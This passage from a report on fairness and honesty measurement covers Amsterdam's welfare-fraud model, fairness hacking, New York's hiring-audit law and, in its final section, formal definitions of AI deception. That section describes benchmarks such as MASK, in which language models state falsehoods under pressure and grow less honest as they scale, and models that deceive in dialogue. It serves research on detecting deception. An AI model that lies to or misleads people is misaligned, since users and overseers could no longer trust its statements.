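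Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the system together. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the system's history, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis. The city gave the journalists its code and documents. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals.

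The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, employees checked every flag and made the final decision on every application. An investigation could still be distressing, since officials could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. By the city's figures, more than half of its investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

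The city had to choose what "fair" would mean. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged people wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group) | 13.7% | 17.7% |

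The fairness measures conflicted here as they did in the COMPAS dispute. A flag was more likely to be wrong for a Dutch applicant, but a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong was more likely to be flagged. The city chose to equalize the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It rejected the second measure in the table because it considered it more about efficiency than about the effect on vulnerable groups.

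In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, and experts reviewed the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than citizens, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also examined its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

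The developers then reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. Among applicants whose cases had merited investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other applicants they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data the model learned from. In tests, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

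### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants.

The accounts differ on how well the model performed. The journalists found that it increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at identifying the right applications. According to the city's project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because the journalists' articles differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. If they did not, neither side had a direct comparison.

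In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the project because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The project's manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city council agreed with the alderman in April 2024.

No human process could meet that standard either. About six weeks before the decision, the city's executive had accepted in a letter to the audit office (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023) that bias is at least as hard to detect in human decisions as in an algorithm. It had also promised to discuss with the council how far the city could exclude bias. When the project ended, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

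### Why the bias reversed

Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, which is 22% more. If the model's true error rates were the same for both sexes, a gap at least this large would still appear about 16% of the time. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, the probability would be about 3%. The same 22% gap could therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence of bias, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged. The journalists also compared results for eight demographic characteristics, which made it more likely that they would find a gap by chance. The city was justified in calling its analysis inconclusive.

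The live applicants also differed from the people in the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If this were the only difference between the two populations, an applicant with a score of 0.56 would have had about a 9% chance of meriting investigation. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the model flagged so many people because the city's threshold was too low.

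Lighthouse Reports treats the reversal of the bias as a separate and harder problem, but the threshold may also have contributed to it. In Hedden's coin example, Room B has more mistaken predictions of heads than Room A at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 Room A still has three and Room B has none. Changing only the threshold can therefore change which group has more false positives. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam. The reweighting may also have overcorrected, if nationality and suspicion were less closely linked among live applicants than in the old cases.

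Investigators' judgments are another possible cause. The city admitted that its label, "investigation-worthy", was open to subjective interpretation. If investigators were quicker to confirm suspicions about non-Dutch applicants, fewer flags on those applicants would count as mistakes, and both the caseworkers and the pilot model would appear biased against Dutch nationals. This cannot be the whole explanation, because experts also reviewed the first model's flags and found the opposite bias.

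The choice of definition made the earlier test results look better than they were, though it did not cause the pilot to fail, since the model failed by the city's own definition. A group's false positive share equals its false positive rate multiplied by the share of its members who have done nothing wrong. The figures for the original model imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong. With equal false positive shares, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would therefore have been 31% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one. The problem would be much smaller in a live population where few people have done anything wrong. If 5% of one group and 9% of another merited investigation, people in the second group who had done nothing wrong would be about 4% more likely to be flagged.

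The city also applied its definition to only some groups. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew after the reweighting. The city had not checked for this, and the journalists found it by adding parents to the comparison. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for nationality would not guarantee fairness to groups such as migrant women.

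Lighthouse Reports also found that as the gap in false positives narrowed, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. Lighthouse describes this trade-off as mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong. The impossibility theorems rule out removing both gaps when base rates differ, but a more accurate model can sometimes reduce both.

### Whether to judge the algorithm or the system around it

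Both cases support a broader criticism of fairness definitions. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, distinguishes formal from substantive algorithmic fairness. Formal fairness concerns whether a particular decision treats people equally, in isolation from what happens before and after it, while substantive fairness concerns whether an algorithm helps to reduce injustice in practice. Green recommends reducing both the social inequalities that feed into a decision and the harm to people it goes against.

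For the hospital, this might mean improving Black patients' access to care and adding places to the program. For Amsterdam, it might mean making investigations less intrusive. De Zwart proposed that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

Green argues that this approach escapes the impossibility theorems. In a sense it does, because the theorems don't apply if the groups' base rates become equal, and violating a fairness criterion matters less if a mistake does little harm. But while a hospital tries to improve access to care, it still has to rank patients for a limited number of places. Ranking them requires a target label, and a better label removed most of the measured gap.

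In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) goes further and argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes". Outcomes also depend on the officials who use the predictions and on whether people can appeal. Narayanan's best example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but a product could treat every group equally and still fail to predict job performance. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers test this. In one test, a video-interview tool scored the same candidate much higher after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

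Smart Check might have ended up in a similar position. If the journalists are right about its performance, equal error rates would not have made it more useful. The health-care score fits Narayanan's view less well. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the score would have selected automatically and 18.2% of those in the program. Doctors had some discretion over who enrolled, but the score's bias seems to have carried over to enrollment almost unchanged.

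Other critics object to scoring people at all. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) concludes that risk profiling in policing, social security and migration has systematically led to human-rights violations. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which included welfare recipients, advised the city to stop in March 2022, before it had test results. The council thought it was disproportionate to process everyone's personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that equalizing error rates does not address.

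But without formal measurement, the researchers and the city could not have shown what was wrong with either system. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health-care score by applying an ordinary fairness criterion to a better outcome measure. Amsterdam's tests showed that the first model and the caseworkers were biased and that the model's bias may have reversed in the pilot, which led the city to stop. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Journalists later found that Rotterdam's model was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers.

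This reply is compatible with much of what the critics want. Narayanan accepts that fairness metrics are useful for diagnosis but objects to treating them as constraints to satisfy. He also credits campaigners for algorithmic fairness with forcing companies and governments to fix some systems. In both cases, failing a criterion was more informative than meeting one. The hospital's score could be calibrated for cost while failing to identify sick patients, and Smart Check did well in testing but not in the pilot.

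Members of the Participation Council had distrusted Smart Check from the start and already believed that the existing process was discriminatory. They were right to worry about both, but it took measurement to discover that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than migrants.

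## Renamed criteria and metrics chosen after the results are known

Amsterdam chose one measure of fairness, explained why, and ended the project after its model failed in the pilot. An organisation that cared more about its reputation could have looked for a measure that the model passed. Researchers have published dozens of these measures, often under names that make them hard to tell apart.

### One condition with several names

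Mitchell and colleagues rewrote the definitions they collected in a common notation, which makes duplicates easy to spot. For software that either flags a person or doesn't, each row of this table is a single condition:

| Condition | Names |
|---|---|
| Both error rates are equal across groups | Error-rate balance, separation, equalized odds |
| Selection rates are equal across groups | Demographic parity, statistical parity, group fairness |
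| The software does not use group membership | Fairness through unawareness, anti-classification, treatment parity |
| Flagged people have the outcome equally often in every group | Predictive parity, equal positive predictive value, equal false discovery rate |

"Group fairness" is the boldest of these names because it calls a comparison of percentages "fairness", which is the concept in dispute. But having several names for the same criterion mostly wastes readers' time, since anyone who looks up the formulas will find that they match.

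A name that covers several conditions does more harm, because two people can both use it correctly and disagree about whether a system qualifies. "Avoiding disparate mistreatment", a phrase from Zafar and colleagues, covers five conditions: equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, equal accuracy, equal outcome rates among flagged people, and equal outcome rates among unflagged people. The software in the two-group table at the beginning of the report meets two of them, equal false negative rates and equal outcome rates among flagged people. It fails the other three. Its accuracy, for example, is 80% in Group A and 92% in Group B.

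"Separation" has a similar problem when software produces scores. It can mean that people with the same outcome have the same average score in each group, or that their scores have the same distribution. Suppose everyone without the outcome scores 0.5 in one group, while in the other group half score 0.2 and half score 0.8. The averages are equal, but if a court flags everyone who scores above 0.7, the false positive rates are 0 and 50%.

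Some criteria have nearly identical names but unrelated meanings. Treatment parity requires software to ignore group membership, while treatment equality requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same in each group. Treatment equality is also similar to Hellman's error ratio parity, but it uses the numbers of errors instead of the error rates. The two-group software satisfies treatment equality because it makes 100 mistakes of each kind in Group A and 40 of each kind in Group B. It fails error ratio parity because the ratio of its false positive rate to its false negative rate is 1 in Group A and 0.25 in Group B.

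Legal terms cause further confusion. Xiang (2020), in *To Prevent Algorithmic Bias*, points out that machine-learning researchers borrow phrases such as "disparate impact" from American discrimination law without keeping their meaning. For example, they often use "protected class" to mean minorities and marginalized groups, but the law protects everyone from discrimination based on race or sex. White men brought many of the landmark cases.

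Some of the dozens of fairness definitions are algebraically equivalent. A table of flags and outcomes gives eight rates, but they come in pairs that add up to 1, so requiring each rate to be equal across groups yields only four distinct conditions. A group's base rate, false positive rate and false negative rate determine every other rate in its table. All criteria based on this table therefore compare the same three numbers in different ways, and researchers can keep inventing them without measuring anything new.

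Meding and Hagendorff report in *Fairness Hacking* (2023) that a 2018 comparison by Friedler and colleagues found that many fairness measures correlate strongly with one another. The measures still aren't interchangeable, because two that correlate across many models can give different results for the one a company wants to sell.

### Choosing the groups, or choosing the measure

P-hacking is when a researcher tries one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant, then reports only that one. Meding and Hagendorff describe a similar practice with fairness measures, which they call fairness hacking. It differs from p-hacking in that a critic may look for a significant gap between groups, while a company would rather find none.

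Someone who has seen the results can get a preferred finding from a single measure by choosing which groups to compare. Meding and Hagendorff simulated an unbiased algorithm that was correct for 75% of 100 people, and randomly gave each person 1,000 yes-or-no attributes. Some attributes still showed large gaps in accuracy by chance. If an attribute splits the people in half, the gap between the halves will exceed 17 percentage points about one time in twenty. Someone who searches 1,000 such attributes can therefore expect to find around 50 gaps that large, as well as many attributes with little or no gap.

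The usual protection is to demand stronger evidence when testing more attributes. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Meding and Hagendorff applied it to a model that predicted how much health care patients would use, trained on a large American survey with 134 yes-or-no attributes. For race, the gaps and their confidence intervals, in percentage points, were:

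| Measure | Gap | Interval without correction | Interval corrected for 134 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Statistical parity | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

All three gaps are significant if race is the only attribute tested. After the correction, the intervals for equal opportunity and error rate include zero, so these two gaps could be due to chance.

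Meding and Hagendorff recommend the correction, but a company accused of racial bias could exploit it. The company can make a racial gap statistically insignificant by also testing 133 other attributes, most of which nobody is worried about. For equal opportunity, one extra attribute would have been enough. The correction therefore protects people only if someone decides beforehand which attributes belong in the analysis.

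The other method is to keep the groups fixed and change the measure. Meding and Hagendorff gave a simulated algorithm a very large difference in accuracy between two groups, and three of their twelve measures failed to detect it. One was the average odds difference, which averages the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. If an algorithm is worse for one group in every way, that group has a lower true positive rate and a higher false positive rate, so the two gaps have opposite signs and cancel.

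For the health-care model, four of the twelve measures indicated bias against white patients and eight indicated bias against Black patients. An engineer could support either conclusion by reporting only one measure. The impossibility theorems imply that some of this conflict is unavoidable when base rates differ.

Meding and Hagendorff call Northpointe's defence of COMPAS arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but then write that they cannot claim either Northpointe or ProPublica did it intentionally. The second statement is better supported, because Northpointe defended its product with a criterion close to the one psychologists had used since Cleary, and its use of a favourable criterion is not evidence that it searched for one.

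### Changing how a model is evaluated

Researchers still have choices to make after fixing the model and the measure. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) uses multiverse analysis, a method borrowed from psychology. The researcher lists the plausible options for every decision, runs the analysis for every combination, and examines the full spread of results.

They used American census data to predict whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. They measured unfairness by the equalized odds difference, the larger of the gaps between racial groups in true positive rate and in false positive rate. It runs from 0, perfectly fair by this measure, to 1. They combined nine design decisions, such as whether to exclude race from the data and where to set the cut-off, to produce 61,440 models. The models' unfairness scores ranged from 0 to 1 and correlated only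 weakly with accuracy.

Simson and colleagues then evaluated every model in 28 ways without changing its predictions. They varied three things:

- whether to compare white people with everyone else combined, or to compare every racial group with every other and take the largest gap
- whether to keep small racial groups in the test data
- whether to use all the test data or one of six subsets, such as only Los Angeles or only US citizens

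For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9. For 5.80% they differed by 1, so the same predictions looked perfectly fair under one evaluation and completely unfair under another. One typical model scored 0.638 when Simson and colleagues compared all the groups on all the data, and 0 under another evaluation.

The 94.51% probably overstates how much freedom an honest evaluator has. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the training data. A test set, especially one limited to a single city, may include only a few people from such a group, so the group's error rate can easily be 0 or 1 by luck. Comparing every group then gives a score near 1, while combining the small groups hides their individual error rates. Some of the options would also be hard to defend, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage excluding small groups. Still, an evaluator who combined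 them could truthfully say that the separate figures were unreliable, and the combined figure could hide real mistreatment of one group.

### Picking the model that got lucky

Developers can mislead themselves in the same way when they choose between models. A developer trains many models, picks the one with the smallest gap between groups in the test data, and then finds that the gap is larger once the model is in use. Black, Gillis and Hall call this discrimination-hacking in their 2024 paper *D-Hacking*.

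They trained four types of model on mortgage records from Boston, using a standard toolkit to reduce the difference in approval rates between men and women. They repeated this ten times, each time dividing the data at random into a part for training and a part for testing. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, was by far the least fair on average:

| Model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on one chosen split |
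|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.08% | 6.74% |
| Decision tree | 10.61% | 12.79% |
| Random forest | 9.47% | 10.92% |
| Support vector machine | 9.01% | 8.40% |

On the split where logistic regression did best, it looked like the fairest of the four. A developer who reports the smallest of ten noisy gaps will usually overstate the model's fairness, even without intending to, because the smallest gap will usually be well below the average.

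A model can also become less fair when it is used on a different population. Black and colleagues trained the same four types of model on loans from Suffolk County, which contains Boston, and tested them on a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression grew from 8.69% to 30.63%. The model with the smallest gap also changed, from the random forest in Suffolk County to the support vector machine in the rural area.

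These experiments show that a misleading result is possible. They used public or simulated data and were designed to expose the problem. To find out whether companies actually produce misleading results this way, someone would have to see the results they chose not to publish.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City tried to make companies publish such results. Local Law 144, which the city enacted in December 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must have it independently audited for bias every year, post the audit online, and tell applicants that they use the software.

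The audit must report an impact ratio for each group, the same ratio of selection rates that the federal four-fifths rule uses. The city did not adopt that rule's 80% threshold or any other, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaking this law.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software chose people who could do the job, or its error rates. The audits cover race and sex, but not age or disability. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

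Employers that use the same vendor may also pool their data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) showed how much pooling can hide. It used records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software recommends applicants based on how they play online games. The records covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022, before enforcement of the law began. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The ratios for all other racial groups were also above 0.8.

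Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio for each position. In 10.62% of the positions with enough applicants to test, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Black applicants sent about a quarter of their applications to these positions. The averages hid this because strong results for some jobs offset poor results for others. In an extreme case, software could recommend only men as doctors and only women as nurses, and the pooled ratio for women would still be 1 if equal numbers applied for each job.

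Federal guidelines apply the four-fifths rule job by job, but the city's worked example appears to combine all the data. There is no sign that pymetrics pooled its figures to hide anything. Its researchers had published the overall ratios, and it tried to remove bias from each model before employers used it. In a study that pymetrics paid for, outside researchers confirmed this for the seven models they inspected. The gaps in real use are therefore a better example of what Black and colleagues warned about than of deliberate hacking.

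### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students spent up to half an hour per employer in late 2023 looking for the documents the law requires. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

Despite the low numbers, the other employers may not have broken the law. The law applies only if the software is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualifies, so two companies can use the same software and only one of them may need an audit. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The study calls this "null compliance", because a missing audit could mean that an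 employer is breaking the law or that it has nothing to audit.

The published audits were favourable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories and later took it down, though it may have stopped using the software in New York.

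This is the best evidence here that companies choose which fairness results to show. It is secondhand, since it depends on what auditors remembered and chose to disclose, but employers had a motive. The city's fines are at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a federal discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a bad ratio could therefore lose less money by breaking the city's law than by disclosing a ratio that a plaintiff could use as evidence.

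Later reviews found that the city had rarely checked compliance. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes faults in how the city handled complaints and reviewed companies. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17.

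The city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In November 2026 the law firm WilmerHale warned clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* to expect more aggressive enforcement from the responsible agency under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. That warning concerns the agency's work as a whole, so it is weak evidence that more employers will publish audits.

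Federal policy has meanwhile moved the other way. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order put the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule under scrutiny, and that the consequences for employment law are unclear. If federal agencies stop bringing cases based on that theory, employers will have less reason either to hide a bad ratio or to fix it.

### Whether the remedies work

Most proposed remedies come from efforts to prevent p-hacking. Meding and Hagendorff want developers to choose and justify their groups and measures before seeing the data, publish that plan, and report confidence intervals. Black and colleagues would also make companies record every analysis they ran. They suggest that regulators test models on data the company has never seen, much as they test banks against hypothetical crises. However, developers can learn to fit a hidden test if regulators reuse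 it.

Simson and colleagues would rather have developers report every plausible evaluation than commit to one. This need not take much computation, since a random 1% of their 61,440 models was enough to identify the most important design decisions almost perfectly. But Meding and Hagendorff are wary of publishing every measure, because the measures reflect different ideas of fairness and a long list of contradictory results may not help anybody. They would want developers to give a reason for each measure they dismiss.

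None of these three papers tested whether companies that adopted the remedies would report their results more honestly. Local Law 144 partly tests fixing the measure in advance, because the city chose the measure. Employers could not switch to a more flattering one, but they could still decide whether the law applied to them, whether to pool their data, and apparently whether to publish. AI companies have even more freedom when they can also choose which honesty tests to report for their models.

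Preregistration might have helped more in New York if it had covered the audits themselves. The city keeps no central collection of them, so nobody can tell when one is missing. If employers had to register each audit before it began, the city could at least ask about results that were never published.

Bommasani and colleagues report the share of positions with a significant gap for Black applicants both with a correction for multiple tests (10.6%) and without it (17.6%). They use the lower figure as their main result, but explain that the higher one may matter just as much in law, because an agency could investigate a single employer. This fuller reporting gives readers the numbers they need to dispute the choice of main result.

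## Formal definitions of deception

Most fairness measures use the same data: predictions, group membership and recorded outcomes. Formal definitions of deception differ in which facts they use. Each family considers some, but not all, of what the speaker believed, what the speaker wanted, what the listener came to believe and what was true.

Researchers often start from the informal definition of strategic deception in Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023). The definition requires a systematic attempt to mislead for some purpose, so it excludes a pathological liar whose lies serve no plan and a model that flatters people only because its training data contained flattery.

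Apollo adapted this from two earlier definitions. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues had required that deceivers not believe what they get others to believe. Apollo dropped this condition, partly because people can deceive by making a claim they think is only probably false. Peter Park and colleagues had required the deceiver to succeed, while Apollo requires only an attempt. The formal definitions differ on both points.

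### Intention and belief in causal games

A causal game is a causal model in which some variables are players' decisions and others are their payoffs. Ward's group used these games to define belief and intention in terms of behaviour alone. Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a war game.

A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It knows its strength and chooses to defend or retreat. A target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller earns 2 points if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

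Suppose the target attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller then earns 2 points by defending and 1 by retreating, so every signaller defends. The target has no reason to change its policy either, since nine out of ten defenders are strong.

The definitions are as follows:

- **Belief.** A player believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it is false.
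- **Intention.** A player intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the player would be content with the other policy.
- **Deception.** A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the proposition, and the signaller does not believe it.

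A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions for deception. The target believes that the signaller is strong, because it acts as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, and it would attack if it knew the signaller was weak. The signaller intends to prevent an attack, because if the target never attacked, a weak signaller would retreat and earn 3 points instead of 2. The signaller doesn't believe that it is strong.

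This last condition holds because the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak. Under the behavioural definition, it therefore has no belief about its own strength, even though it has observed that strength. So the definition can't distinguish a salesman who knows that a car is unsafe from one who never checked, if both would call it safe either way.

Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train signallers in two ways. One method removed the signaller's influence on the target from its training, and the other rejected any policy that met the definition of deception. Both produced an honest signaller in the war game. In their second game, the target guesses a number that only the signaller can see, and the signaller earns points only through that guess. Removing the signaller's influence left it with nothing to learn. The deception check let it learn to report the number honestly,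 because the definition separates honest influence from dishonest influence.

The check covers every possible state of the game, using a fixed target and a reference policy already known to be safe. Nobody can list every possible state of an ordinary conversation or write down what each party gains from it.

### Effect and benefit

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, leave intention out. They follow biologists who study animal signals and care about what a signal does, whatever the animal has in mind. A signaller sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if:

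1. the action brings the signaller an actual or potential benefit;
2. the action is a rational response to the belief, allowing for the limits of the receiver's reasoning;
3. the belief conflicts with what the signaller believes.

An observer can check the first two conditions without knowing what the signaller wanted. The third refers to the signaller's belief, so applying the definition to a machine still requires attributing beliefs to it, though not intentions.

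It also allows a statement to count as deceptive when the belief it produces is true. Suppose a seller wrongly thinks that a roof leaks and tells the buyer it is sound. The buyer's belief conflicts with the seller's, so the statement is deceptive even though the buyer has learned the truth. Elsewhere in the survey, Chen and colleagues describe deception as inducing false beliefs, which would exclude this case.

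The benefit condition excludes very little, because the benefit can be potential, indirect or long-term. A chatbot rewarded for pleasing people might benefit from almost any answer that somebody likes.

### Statements that contradict a belief

Lying is narrower than deception and easier to test. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines it as making a statement S that differs from the speaker's belief B, intending the receiver to accept S as true. The benchmark tests language models in 1,500 situations that give them a reason to make a false statement.

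The test first puts the model under pressure to lie, for example by asking it to write a press statement that would look better with a false figure. It then asks about the same fact three times without pressure, and adds two related questions if the answer is yes or no. A second language model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares them. If the neutral answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief. An evasive answer under pressure does not count as a lie. The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of all situations in which the model lies.

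Ren and colleagues defined honesty separately from accuracy because developers had confused the two. In 2023, for example, the AI company Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models give "accurate and factual information". Treating accuracy as honesty makes models seem more honest when they have only learned more facts. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score fell (−0.60).

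Ren and colleagues don't test for the intent in the definition. They assume it because they chose situations where a false statement could plausibly mislead somebody. They also left out lies of omission.

They checked the labels in two ways. On 150 examples, hand labelling agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it had lied, using questions meant to remove the pressure. Its answers matched the test's labels in 83.6% of cases that were clearly honest or dishonest. This second check is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can recognise that an earlier statement was false without having intended to deceive.

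### Beliefs that move away from the truth

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measure what happens to the listener. They represent the truth as a list of facts φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if false. Let b₀ be the listener's probabilities for these facts before the conversation and bₙ the probabilities after the speaker's n utterances. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

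(1/n) × (Σ|φᵢ − bₙ,ᵢ| − Σ|φᵢ − b₀,ᵢ|).

Belief misalignment is the growth in the listener's total error per utterance. Suppose a house is small and has no garage. The buyer starts with a probability of 0.5 that it is large and 0.5 that it has a garage, so the total error is 1.0. The seller calls the house spacious, and the buyer's probability that it is large rises to 0.9. The total error is now 1.4, so the belief misalignment is 0.4.

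If the seller had admitted that the house is small and the buyer's probability had fallen to 0.1, the score would have been −0.4. An older measure, deceptive regret, depends only on how far beliefs move, so it gives 0.4 for both the honest seller and the dishonest one.

Belief misalignment is zero if the buyer already wrongly believes there is a garage and the seller doesn't mention it, because the seller's silence doesn't change that belief. Some philosophers, though, count allowing a person to keep a false belief as deception.

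### Four cases

The definitions disagree even on simple cases:

- **Honest mistake.** A seller sincerely tells a buyer that a roof is sound, but it leaks.
- **True but misleading remark.** A seller who knows that the roof leaks says, truthfully, that it passed an inspection, but leaves out that the inspection was ten years ago.
- **Lie in role-play.** Someone asks a model to play a guard who lies to the president, and knows that the answer is fiction.
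- **Coin-flip system.** Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and doesn't admit it.

| Is it deceptive? | Causal games | Effect and benefit | Contradicted belief (MASK) | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
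| Honest mistake | No | No | No | Yes |
| True but misleading remark | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lie in role-play | No | No | Yes | No |
| Coin-flip system, when it trades and denies it | No | Unclear | Rarely | Yes |

The answers for the misleading remark assume that the seller made it to win the sale and that the buyer was misled by it. The answers for role-play treat the person at the keyboard as the listener. If researchers treat the fictional president as the listener instead, the role-play can also count as deception under the three other definitions.

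The coin-flip system has no intention to deceive, because its coins don't land a particular way in order to mislead anyone. Whether it meets the conditions of Chen and colleagues depends on whether the result of the first coin counts as a belief. MASK works fairly well here. If the system answered all five neutral questions by flipping coins, the answers would agree one time in 16, and its answer under pressure would contradict them in half of those cases, so it would appear to lie about 3% of the time. Belief misalignment can count against the system up to half the time, because falsely admitting to a trade is just as wrong as falsely denying one.

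The definitions also disagree about the war game. If the target knows that every signaller defends, it learns nothing from seeing one defend. Its estimate of the chance that the signaller is strong stays at 90%, so its belief misalignment is zero. But under the causal-game definition, the weak signaller has deceived it.

### Which measure matches human judgment

Abdulhai and colleagues tested their measure against people's opinions. They had language models talk to each other in four tasks: a seller invites a buyer to a house showing, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two parties bargain over a set of items. The speaker had private information, such as the true features of the house, and the listener was not told to be suspicious.

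They scored the dialogues with five measures. Another language model judged what share of the speaker's utterances were deceptive (deception count), how deceptive they were on a scale from 1 to 5 (deception rating), and what share gave false information (falsehood count). The other two measures, deceptive regret and belief misalignment, use a language model's estimates of what the listener believes. Twenty people then rated 60 of the dialogues, 15 from each task, on the same 1-to-5 scale.

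| Measure | House showing | Nutrition | Charity | Bargaining | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception count | 0.364 | 0.124 | 0.170 | 0.395 | 0.672 |
| Deception rating | 0.525 | 0.443 | 0.272 | 0.471 | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | 0.389 | 0.185 | 0.167 | 0.398 | 0.609 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.301 | 0.391 | 0.327 | 0.392 | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | 0.419 | 0.412 | 0.512 | 0.362 | 0.788 |

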